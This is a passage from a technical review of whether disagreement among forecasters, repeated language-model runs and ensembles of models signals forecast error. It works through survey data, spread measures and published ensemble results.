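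Zarnowitz and Lambros could compare disagreement with stated uncertainty because a quarterly American survey asked respondents for both a point forecast and the chances, out of 100, that growth or inflation would fall in each of several intervals. They used the replies of 80 regular participants about the years 1969 to 1981. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the point forecasts, and stated uncertainty as the average standard deviation of the individual probability distributions. The averages below are in percentage points, and GNP (gross national product) is in current dollars.

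| Quarters before the end of the target year | GNP growth: disagreement | GNP growth: stated uncertainty | Inflation: disagreement | Inflation: stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ | 1.14 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 3½ | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 2½ | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 1½ | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Disagreement was usually smaller than stated uncertainty and fell much faster as the year went on. When Zarnowitz and Lambros pooled all four horizons, the correlation between disagreement and uncertainty was 0.71 for GNP growth and 0.53 for inflation. Within single horizons, only three of the eight correlations were significant even at the 10% level, and both correlations at the shortest horizon were slightly negative, though each was based on only 10 to 13 observations. One explanation they offer is that forecasters have more reason to stay close to the consensus when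 the future is unclear, because they want to avoid mistakes that others don't make.

Stated uncertainty isn't the same as error, and the survey also shows that forecasters can err in the same direction as a group. At the longest horizon, their point forecasts of inflation were too low by 1.20 percentage points on average, while the forecasters typically differed from one another by only 0.70 points.

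### Shocks that disagreement leaves out

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, explain why disagreement can miss so much. They split each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares, caused by later shocks to the whole economy, and a part specific to that forecaster. If the two parts are unrelated, their variances add:

U = D + σ²_λ.

Here U is the uncertainty of a typical forecaster, D is the disagreement (the variance of the forecasts) and σ²_λ is the variance of the common shocks that occur between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the standard deviation of inflation forecasts is 0.5 percentage points and that of the common shocks is 1.0. A typical forecaster's error then has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.1 percentage points. If the economy becomes more volatile and the standard deviation of the common shocks doubles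 to 2.0, that of the error rises to about 2.1, while disagreement stays at 0.5.

The formula gives even less reason to use disagreement as a signal of the average forecast's error. Averaging N forecasters shrinks D to D/N, just as averaging repeated runs shrinks their sampling noise, but leaves σ²_λ unchanged. Disagreement can still predict the error of the average, but only if forecasters tend to disagree more when large common shocks are likely.

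Lahiri and Sheng tested the model on later data from the same American survey. They concluded that disagreement is a reasonable substitute for uncertainty when the economy is stable, but less reliable in volatile periods and at longer horizons, where common shocks have more time to accumulate. The averages from 1969 to 1981 don't fit the prediction about horizons well, because disagreement fell furthest below stated uncertainty in the forecasts made closest to the end of the year. For GNP growth at the longest horizon, disagreement even exceeded stated uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Forecasters may report their own uncertainty inaccurately, and may narrow their ranges too little as information arrives.

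Glas (2020), in *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage*, examined the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2018 and found that disagreement was generally a poor proxy for uncertainty. The strength of the link depended on the variable, the forecast horizon, the statistic used for dispersion, and whether Glas calculated disagreement from people's point forecasts or from the means of their probability distributions.

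The relationship was weaker when Glas looked separately at the years before and after the start of the Great Recession, so part of the link over the whole period may come from the difference between the two eras rather than from quarter-to-quarter changes. Uncertainty was related to general policy uncertainty, while disagreement was more closely related to expected swings in financial markets. Glas and Hartmann (2016) had earlier found, in *Inflation uncertainty, disagreement and monetary policy*, that individual uncertainty about inflation was higher when monetary policy was loose, whereas disagreement rose when it was tight.

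However, *A Multivariate Analysis of Forecast Disagreement* (Dovern, 2014) found that disagreement among forecasters of the euro area rose in downturns and correlated positively with general economic uncertainty.

### Human crowds and yes-or-no events

Crowds of people forecasting binary events are the closest human equivalent to a set of sampled forecasts, because each person gives a probability. Little direct evidence shows whether their disagreement predicts the crowd's Brier score. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, had suitable data from 2,365 forecasters on 166 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2013. Their statistical model estimates the disagreement on each question as a variance in log-odds. It was 2.43 for whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expanded bailout fund by a deadline, and 1.77 for whether Japan's Nikkei share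 index would finish a given day at or above 9,500. They think it reasonable to assume that people disagree more on difficult questions, but they did not test whether the crowd scored worse on those questions.

Their results also show why forecasters can agree with each other while their average is wrong. The forecasters' probabilities were collectively too close to 0.5, even though the individuals were well calibrated overall. This can happen when people hold different evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two forecasters each have independent evidence that raises its probability to 0.80. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The forecasters' average is still 0.80, which is too low even though they agree.

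*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes earlier work that predicted the outcomes of binary events from people's forecasts and more than 40 other variables. The most important variables were how extreme a forecast was and how far it was from the group consensus. Weights based on that model improved the combined forecast, so a forecaster's distance from the crowd was useful for deciding how much weight to give that person, which is a different task from deciding which of the crowd's combined forecasts to doubt.

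Metaculus predictions were less accurate on questions where they had moved more over time, according to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. Movement may indicate difficulty, but a user can see its full extent only after the question closes, whereas the spread among a model's repeated runs is available immediately.

### When spread follows error

Spread is informative in a weather ensemble because the instability that makes the forecast go wrong also drives the members apart. Disagreement among economists reflects some of what makes the economy hard to predict, such as conflicting indicators, but not an oil shock that nobody expected. A language model's spread should track error to the extent that hard questions lead its runs to different evidence or conclusions. If the runs differ mostly through chance wording, the spread may be just as wide on easy questions. Spread will also fail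 to signal an error when every run relies on the same news and an unexpected resignation then overturns the forecast.

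## Drawing repeated forecasts from one model and measuring their spread

To measure spread, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a repeated forecast. Sending the same prompt again, rewording the question and restarting the research all produce new forecasts, but the spreads differ in width and meaning. The result also depends on the number of runs and the measure of spread. For forecasts near 0 or 1, switching from one reasonable measure to another can change which of two questions has the wider spread.

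### What changes from one run to the next

The most limited kind of repeat keeps the prompt fixed, including the evidence, so only the model's random choice of words varies. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, each question comes with a fixed set of dated news summaries, and the model answers five times at a temperature of 1.0. Aitchison and colleagues research each question once, store the results in a static prompt, and draw three forecasts from each model. In both designs, the spread measures how much the forecast depends on chance differences in reasoning about the same evidence.

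Some variation remains even at the lowest temperature. Computers can round the model's calculations slightly differently from one call to the next, and users generally can't prevent this. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts then diverge. This effect was small in the system Soru and Marshall built on GPT-4o, described in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025). They set the temperature and top-p (which limits the model to its most likely next words) as low as the model allowed, and the probabilities stayed within 1% across runs. Such settings are useful for getting a repeatable number, but they leave almost no spread to measure.

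Rewording a question between samples adds the model's sensitivity to phrasing to the spread. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* by asking a GPT-5.1 system that searches the web about both an event and its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to 1. The squared difference between their sum and 1 averaged 0.0468 with one run of each question and 0.0112 with the mean of ten runs of each.

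Those two figures let us roughly separate the effect of chance from that of wording. Averaging ten independent runs cuts the chance part to a tenth but leaves any consistent effect of the wording unchanged. If N is the chance part and W the wording part, then N + W = 0.0468 and N/10 + W = 0.0112, which gives N ≈ 0.040 and W ≈ 0.007. Most of the contradiction between single runs was therefore noise. The remaining 0.007 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.08 between the sum and 1, which more runs of the same two wordings would not close. Sampling under both wordings would make part of this error show up as spread.

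Murphy describes five runs of the agent that each did their own research on a Metaculus tournament question, "Will WorldAtlas.com display the Gulf of America before July 1, 2025?" President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January. The runs all started at 0.50, made different searches, and ended with a mean forecast of 0.57 and a spread of 0.20. The question resolved No, so the mean forecast scored 0.32.

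One of the five runs finished at 0.28, while the other four averaged 0.64. That run's estimate fell to 0.05 after a first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 0.65 when the agent found the executive order and a matching change on Google Maps, and stayed there through seven steps of inconclusive searching. It dropped to 0.28 in the final reasoning, with no new search result, when the agent connected two signs that the site used static map images, which someone would have to edit by hand. The agent missed this in the other four runs. Although the runs had searched separately, the most accurate one differed mainly in how the agent reasoned about evidence it already had.

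A nested design can separate the effect of searching from the effect of reasoning. The researcher runs several searches and draws several forecasts from the evidence each one returns. Suppose one search leads to forecasts of 0.60 and 0.64, and another to 0.80 and 0.84. The standard deviation is 0.02 within each pair and 0.10 between the pair averages, 0.62 and 0.82. The variances add up to 0.0004 + 0.01 = 0.0104, for an overall standard deviation of 0.102. Nearly all of the variance comes from the searches, so a researcher who repeated only the reasoning on the first set of evidence would have measured a standard deviation of 0.02.

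Repeating the whole pipeline also lets software faults affect the spread. In Murphy's system, a failed run can fall back to a forecast of 0.50. If four runs return 0.95 and the fifth times out and falls back to 0.50, the recorded spread is 0.18 even though every completed run agreed. When an agent using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 worked without a structured summary of its evidence, it submitted a forecast in only 6.2% of its runs on market questions, and Murphy left those results out. Failed runs need to be dropped or repeated before calculating the spread.

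Runs made weeks apart are not true repeats, because the news changes and the model may change too. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) warn in *CFOs Meet LLMs* that "gpt-5.4" is only an alias, and that the version behind it can change without notice.

### Reading a spread from a single call

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it picks one. When the next token is the forecast, these probabilities give a distribution over numbers. Soru and Marshall use this distribution to get both a forecast and an uncertainty from one call to the model. They weight each number Pᵢ by e^wᵢ, where wᵢ is its log probability. The forecast is the weighted mean of the numbers, and the uncertainty is their weighted standard deviation.

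Suppose the model gives 0.60 a weight of 0.3, 0.70 a weight of 0.5, and 0.80 a weight of 0.2. The weighted mean is 0.69. The weighted variance is 0.3 × 0.09² + 0.5 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.11² = 0.0049, so the standard deviation is 0.07. Drawing that one token thousands of times would give the same result but take far more computation.

Soru and Marshall's system scored 0.186 on 72 test events, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. The system also had news, data on trends and a calibration step that plain GPT-4o lacked, so the difference in scores doesn't show that the uncertainty was informative.

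The method measures only the uncertainty that remains when the model writes the number. If the model reasons first, that reasoning may already have determined the answer. At the end of the WorldAtlas run that finished at 0.28, the token probabilities would probably have clustered around 0.28, with no sign that four other runs had reached much higher numbers. The single-call spread is closest to repeated sampling when the model answers immediately, without reasoning or searching. The method also requires access to the token probabilities, which GPT-5.1, for example, does not provide.

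Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to revise the GPT-5.1 forecasts by answering yes or no. The revised forecast was the token probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This method gives no separate measure of spread, because the variance of a yes-or-no answer depends only on its probability.

### How wide the spread usually is

Publications often report accuracy with and without averaging but not the spread. One can still use the ambiguity decomposition to calculate a typical spread from the accuracy gained by averaging. For *AIA Forecaster*, this spread is about 0.07 or 0.08.

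The GPT-5.1 system of Yuan and colleagues seems to vary more. One run scored 0.1517, and the mean of ten runs' forecasts scored 0.1417. The difference of 0.0100 is the variance of the ten runs around their own mean, which gives a standard deviation of 0.100. Ten runs lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the long-run average, and correcting for this by multiplying the variance by 10/9 raises the standard deviation to 0.105. The values for both systems are inferred from average scores.

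They are also imprecise, because the single-run score comes from one random draw per question and luck affects it.

The method also averages variances, which gives more weight to questions with wide spreads. If the runs have a standard deviation of 0.03 on nine questions out of ten and 0.20 on the tenth, the method would return about 0.07, more than twice the spread on most of the questions. An inferred standard deviation of 0.07 could therefore come from a system whose runs usually agree closely but occasionally differ widely.

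### How the design of the system changes the spread

Murphy ran the agent five times per question with and without its belief state, a running record of probability and evidence. On market questions, the belief state cut the average standard deviation from 0.094 to 0.030 with Gemini-3.1-Pro and from 0.105 to 0.032 with Gemini-3-Flash, but the spread rose slightly with GPT-5.4.

Accuracy on these questions followed a similar pattern, improving for both Gemini models and falling slightly for GPT-5.4, though that decline was within the margin of error. Gemini-3.1-Pro's Brier score, converted from the index Murphy reports, fell from about 0.045 to 0.025. Lower noise alone can't easily explain this gain. When five runs are averaged, cutting the standard deviation from 0.094 to 0.030 lowers the Brier score by only (0.0088 − 0.0009)/5, or about 0.0016, unless a few questions had far wider spreads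 than the average. The belief state must also have moved the average forecast closer to the right answer. Murphy does not know exactly why it helped the Gemini models but not GPT-5.4.

The market price may be part of the explanation. Murphy put the current price in the prompt for these questions, and repeating it would have scored about 0.034, better than the Gemini-3.1-Pro agent did without a belief state. The belief state may have kept the runs closer to the price except where they had good evidence for moving away from it. That would both reduce the spread and improve the score, but Murphy's results don't isolate this effect.

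Showing the model a market price can reduce the spread without any change in the evidence. Suppose five runs would have answered 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 without seeing the price, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the price is 0.80 and each run gives it 80% of the weight, the forecasts become 0.72, 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the price is wrong, its error affects every run, yet the spread is only a fifth of what it was. Withholding the price during the runs and combining it with their mean afterwards would preserve the original spread.

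Other numbers in a prompt can also act as anchors. Graham and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play the finance chief of a particular company and use web search to rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. Where possible, the prompt included the real person's earlier answers and the model's own earlier estimates for that person. The model was called three times for each of 6,075 survey responses, and the standard deviation across the three calls averaged 2.22 points. The anchors probably account for some of that consistency. Yet the model's ratings explained only about 27% of the variation in the executives' answers. These were survey answers rather than probabilities of events, but they show that repeated calls can agree closely and still predict the target only moderately well.

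Training can narrow the spread as well. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the model makes eight forecasts per question during training, and the procedure raises the probability of forecasts that scored better than the group's average. A single forecast's expected Brier score includes the variance of the model's answers, so a model can improve its reward just by varying its answers less.

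The published scores suggest that this happened. The table compares the average score of single forecasts with the score of the median of five, and the spread estimate treats that median as a mean. Averaging five runs removes four-fifths of the variance, so the estimate is found by dividing the difference between the two scores by 0.8 and taking the square root. The last column shows the improvement in Brier score that the study attributes to lower noise, as a percentage of the untrained model's score.

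| Training reward | Single forecasts | Median of five | Implied spread | Improvement from lower noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | 0.10 | n/a |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| Logarithmic score | 0.1653 | 0.1627 | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spherical score | 0.1680 | 0.1648 | 0.06 | −0.4% |
| Beta score, weighted towards low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.1645 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
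| Beta score, weighted towards 0.5 | 0.1731 | 0.1701 | 0.06 | −1.6% |

By this estimate, every trained version has a narrower spread than the untrained model, including the two that the study found to be noisier. The two results are compatible because "noise" in the study covers all variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to outcomes, not just the spread within each question. It excludes any general tendency to forecast too high or too low. If a model always answers 0.10 too high on questions about one country and 0.10 too low on questions about another, that counts as noise, but repeated runs on any one question can still agree perfectly. The differences in implied spread among the trained versions are too small to interpret.

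A spread of 0.05 could be unusually wide for one system and narrow for another. So a threshold for doubting a forecast has to be set using forecasts made with the same model, prompt and settings, and changing any of these may make the threshold invalid.

### How many runs to make

Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first five runs. The team behind AIA Forecaster tested this by drawing groups of different sizes from 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 market questions, and chose ten runs as a conservative standard. With a single run per question, even the average score over all the questions varied considerably between draws.

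It takes more runs to estimate the spread well than the mean. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from K runs has a typical relative error of about 1/√(2(K − 1)).

| Runs | Typical error in the estimated standard deviation | 95% range if the true value is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.05 to 0.15 |
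| 20 | 16% | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.08 to 0.12 |

With five runs per question, two questions with the same true spread of 0.10 could easily show spreads of 0.06 and 0.14. This imprecision makes any real correlation between spread and error look weaker. If true spreads average 0.10 across questions with a standard deviation of 0.05, five runs would shrink the correlation to about 78% of its true size, and ten would shrink it to about 88%. A weak correlation in a study with three or five runs may therefore partly reflect imprecise measurement of spread.

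Real forecasts often aren't normally distributed, which can make the problem worse. If one run in ten finds a decisive fact, five runs will all miss it 59% of the time, and ten will all miss it 35% of the time. The spread looks narrow when every run misses the fact and wide when only some do.

The formula for the standard deviation also matters when the number of runs, K, is small. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by K gives the variance of those runs, but on average it understates the system's underlying variance by 20% with five runs and 10% with ten. Dividing by K − 1 corrects this. The choice doesn't affect a ranking of questions that all have the same number of runs, but it can distort the ranking if failed runs leave questions with different numbers of runs.

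### Choosing a measure of spread

The standard deviation of the probabilities is a natural default when the Brier score measures error, because its square is exactly the amount by which averaging the forecasts lowers the score. Its main weakness is sensitivity to outliers. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is barely affected by a single stray run. This is an advantage if the run was a software failure, but it hides useful information if the run was the only one to take the static maps into account.

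Another option is the share of runs above 50%, which treats each forecast as a vote. This discards most of the information, since a run at 0.51 counts as agreeing with one at 0.99 but not with one at 0.49. Counting runs this way makes more sense when the threshold matters for a decision. If a company would cancel a launch when the chance of failure exceeds 5%, the share of runs above 0.05 shows how often the system would recommend cancelling.

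The standard deviation of the log-odds gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1 than to equal differences near 0.5. For example, forecasts of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 have a standard deviation of 0.017 in probabilities, and forecasts of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 have a standard deviation of 0.041. In log-odds, the first set becomes −4.60, −3.89 and −2.94, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and the second becomes −0.20, 0 and 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The first set is therefore narrower in probabilities but about four times as wide in log-odds.

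Both rankings are reasonable. Moving a forecast from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changes its expected Brier score, but it makes the forecast probability five times as high, which could matter a great deal if the event is a disaster. Murphy uses log-odds in a rule that adjusts forecasts according to how much the runs disagree.

Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so systems have to keep forecasts away from those values, and the chosen limits can affect the result. Murphy's agent restricts submitted forecasts to between 0.02 and 0.98, but restricts forecasts from runs that time out to between 0.05 and 0.95. If two runs both arrived at 0.01 and one timed out, they would enter the calculation as 0.02 and 0.05, almost one unit apart in log-odds purely because of the different limits.

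Aitchison and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare pairs of models. It measures how far two forecasts are from their average, using the information-theoretic distance between probability distributions. The same measure extends to any number of runs:

JS = H(m) − average of H(pₖ), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Here pₖ is the forecast from run k, m is the mean forecast, and H is entropy, which is highest at 0.50 and zero at 0 and 1. The divergence is zero when all runs agree. When the runs are fairly close together, it is roughly s²/(2m(1 − m)), where s is their standard deviation. Since m(1 − m) is the largest variance possible at that mean, the divergence is then roughly proportional to the variance as a share of its maximum. This partly corrects for spreads tending to be wider near 50%.

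The following table applies all five measures to four sets of forecasts. The last set is the one with four agreeing runs and one failed run recorded as 0.50.

| Sampled forecasts | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Share above 50% | Log-odds standard deviation | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.02 | 0% | 0.68 | 0.005 |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 33% | 0.16 | 0.003 |
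| 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.028 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 | 80% | 1.18 | 0.108 |

Mantic, an AI forecasting company, proposes basing the measure of disagreement on the scoring rule instead. It suggests calculating, before the outcome is known, how much the forecasters' scores would differ under each possible outcome. The measure is meant to be zero when forecasters agree, grow with disagreement, use the same units as Metaculus scores, and also work for numerical and multiple-choice questions.

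Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, in which a binary forecast earns 100 × log₂(p/0.5) points, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For the forecasts of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 95 points if the event happened and 3 points if it did not. For 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, it would be about 12 points either way. A single standard deviation of the forecasts cannot show that the disagreement in the first set affects the scores far more in the unlikely case that the event happens.

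### Why semantic entropy needs adapting

Researchers who study factual errors in language models often measure disagreement with semantic entropy. They sample several text answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, usually using another language model, and calculate the entropy of the group sizes. Grouping keeps differences in phrasing from counting as disagreement. If eight of ten answers say in different words that a treaty was signed in Paris and two say Rome, the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50.

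Grouping sampled answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups works poorly when the answers are probabilities, because numbers can be close without meaning the same thing. Taken literally, 70% and 71% are different claims, so forecasts of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74 would form five groups and have an entropy of 1.61, the highest possible for five answers. Forecasts of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 would have the same entropy. Forecasts of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90 would have a lower entropy, 0.67, despite their extreme disagreement.

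Sorting the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, reduces the problem but makes the result depend on where the boundaries fall. Forecasts of 0.39 and 0.41 would count as different, while 0.21 and 0.39 would count as the same.

If a model is asked for a plain yes or no and answers yes in 70% of runs, the entropy is 0.61, but that may just reflect an estimate that the event has a 70% chance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by subtracting the average entropy of the individual forecasts from the entropy of their average, so five forecasts of 0.70 give a divergence of zero.

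Semantic grouping could still be useful for comparing the reasons behind the forecasts. A judge model could group runs by their main argument, such as whether they considered how WorldAtlas updates its maps. Suppose two runs both return 0.60, one based on a quick update and weak political pressure, the other on a slow update and strong pressure. Every numerical measure would show perfect agreement, but the grouping would show that the runs' reasons conflict.

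## Disagreement between different models

Repeated runs of one model can all make a mistake that another model avoids. Suppose one model has learned an outdated rule about how many votes a treaty needs, and its three runs put the chance of ratification at 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32. A second model has learned the current rule and returns 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72. The spread within each model is about 0.02, but the spread across all six forecasts is 0.20. The gap between the two models' averages is the between-model part of the spread. It shows that at least one model is badly wrong, but not which one. If both models had learned the outdated rule, there would be no gap to reveal the error.

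### What more models can reveal

Two quantities determine how much several models disagree and how much averaging them helps. Let B be the models' average Brier score. Let C be the average product of two different models' errors on the same question, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. C is large when the models tend to miss in the same direction. For M models,

score of the mean forecast = C + (B − C)/M

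average variance among the models = (1 − 1/M)(B − C).

The first line comes from squaring the models' average error, which gives M squared errors and M(M − 1) products of different models' errors, all divided by M². The second line then follows from the ambiguity decomposition. Adding models shrinks B − C, the part of the error that they do not share, but leaves C unchanged. The variance among the models depends only on B − C. C contains any mistakes the models have in common and the irreducible uncertainty, which they share because they all forecast the same outcome.

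The difference between single runs of two models includes sampling noise as well as any real disagreement between the models. If each model has a within-model spread of 0.07, one run of each will typically differ by about 0.10 even when their long-run averages are identical. Averaging three runs of each model before comparing them reduces that difference to about 0.06. Many studies collect only one forecast per model, so their figures combine the spread within models with the spread between them.

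### How much of their error models share

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures, but does not separate their effects. Web search can also cause shared mistakes, since models that read the same news report can all repeat its errors.

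Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for one probability on each of 568 resolved Metaculus questions, giving them only the title and background. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect one noisy forecaster.

That conclusion is too strong, because the shared outcome alone raises the correlation. Suppose irreducible uncertainty averages 0.12, and each of two models adds an independent error with variance 0.04. Both would score 0.16, about the same as Claude's 0.161 in this test. Their total errors would have a correlation of 0.12/0.16 = 0.75, even though the errors the models added were independent.

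Spiro reports scores of 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182 for the three models, where lower is better. Together with the reported biases and correlations, these scores imply that any two models typically differed a good deal, by 0.25 to 0.3 in probability. The mean of all three forecasts would have scored about 0.150, better than any one model.

The same calculation gives a C of about 0.137, so adding more models with the same overlap could not have brought the score below that. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on these questions, so the irreducible uncertainty given what the crowd knew was at most 0.084. That leaves at least 0.05 of error that the models shared, some of it probably because they lacked news that the crowd had. Leakage makes all these figures less certain, because some questions resolved as early as 2019, and a model that has memorized an outcome will disagree with one that hasn't.

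Models agreed much more closely when forecasting football. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The average correlation between two models' forecasts was 0.943. The study's Brier score adds the squared errors for the three outcomes, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. Individual models scored between 0.506 and 0.546, and averaging all seven forecasts gave a score only 0.0047 better than the models' average score.

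By the ambiguity decomposition, that 0.0047 is the sum of the three outcomes' variances across the seven models, which implies a typical spread of about 0.04 for each outcome. This is narrower than the 0.07 to 0.10 inferred earlier for repeated runs of single systems on other kinds of question, and it includes any sampling noise in the seven models' forecasts.

The close agreement may have been justified. With web search two hours before kickoff, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497 and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498, so most of the remaining error was probably irreducible. The models may also have agreed because they relied on the same odds. The share of their explanations that mentioned odds or markets was 60 percentage points higher with search than without it. Search improved the average score by 0.023, about five times the gain from combining the models.

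Schröder and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in its forecast from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.423 for the forecasts in which models were most confident and 0.620 for the least confident ones. Stated confidence could be an alternative to spread as a warning signal, but it is confounded with the forecast in the same way, since a model is likely to be more confident when one team is a strong favourite.

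Results from outside forecasting suggest that models often share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which more capable models made more correlated errors. If that also holds for forecasts, disagreement between the leading models will become a weaker signal of error as they improve.

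### From a plain median to chosen teams

In an early experiment, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) combined forecasts from twelve models, from GPT-4 down to small open models such as Mistral 7B, without regard to how much the models overlapped. Between October 2023 and January 2024, each model answered 31 yes-or-no questions from a live Metaculus tournament three times, and the median of all the answers to a question was the crowd's forecast. The crowd's Brier score was 0.20. The median human forecast, from a tournament with 925 participants, scored 0.19, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.85).

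With 31 questions, the experiment could not rule out a sizeable gap between the model and human crowds. The reported standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.07 in the models' favour to 0.09 in the humans' favour. A further test found the two crowds equivalent to within 0.081, but always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is also within 0.081 of the human score. The model crowd did beat that baseline (p = 0.026).

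The models also shared a bias toward Yes. Their forecasts averaged 57%, although only 45% of the questions resolved Yes. Taking the median does not remove a bias that most of the models share. Three of the twelve models beat the median, led by GPT-4 at 0.15. Schoenegger and colleagues did not examine whether the median was less accurate on questions where the models disagreed more, and 31 questions would have been too few to tell.

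Their second experiment supports keeping forecasts separate until they are averaged. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 after it saw the human median, but a plain average of its original forecast and that median scored 0.13. GPT-4 also changed its forecast more when it had started further from the human median (r = 0.88). Showing a model another forecaster's answer, like showing it a market price, therefore shrinks the disagreement that a user might want to measure.

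Aitchison and colleagues, who work at Mantic, asked which models to combine when a system is limited to five forecasts per question. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b further trained on forecasting questions. Each model made three forecasts on each of 113 binary questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. The team scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with at most three from any one.

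The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Grok was the hardest to replace, although it ranked third in accuracy on its own. The best combination without it scored about 1.7 points lower on Metaculus' logarithmic scale, where raising a forecast from 0.70 to 0.71 on an event that happens adds about 2 points. Leaving out the specially trained model lowered the score by about 0.6 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could largely replace the other. Grok's forecasts differed more from the others, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which fits the idea that a model with different errors adds more to a combination.

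The evidence for this team is weak. Aitchison and colleagues chose it as the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. The limit of three forecasts per model also ruled out teams made up of a single model, although the winning team stayed well within that limit. The calculation used the average of a model's three runs even where a team had only one forecast from that model. A single forecast would be noisier, so the method makes mixed teams look somewhat better than they are.

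In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used far more data, with ForecastBench forecasts by 70 models. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, set aside the most accurate model in each, and combined the others in pairs. With weights learned from separate training data, 28.1% of the 1,121 pairs matched or beat their group's best model, compared with 6.2% for plain averages. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups. Allowing three models per combination raised that to 12 groups, but with four or five it fell back to 11.

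A user might not be able to identify the successful pairs in advance, because Peng and colleagues chose them by their scores on the test questions. Still, even a plain average of two models' forecasts did at least as well as both models in 66% of pairs. Different models therefore contain some complementary information, but a few well-chosen models seem to supply most of it.

### When the direction of a disagreement matters

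Some disagreements between models show which way to move a forecast rather than how uncertain it is. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models, without web search, on 254 questions from the play-money market Manifold. The main test used the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. Douven compared simple averages with two methods trained on 160 earlier questions to combine the models' forecasts: logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and a small neural network.

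| Forecast | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Gemini Pro minus Claude Haiku | 0.243 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Douven searched for a short formula that approximates a neural network of this kind. The simplest useful formula from that search produces the "Gemini Pro minus Claude Haiku" forecast. It subtracts Haiku's probability from Gemini's and applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to the difference, x, to turn it into a probability.

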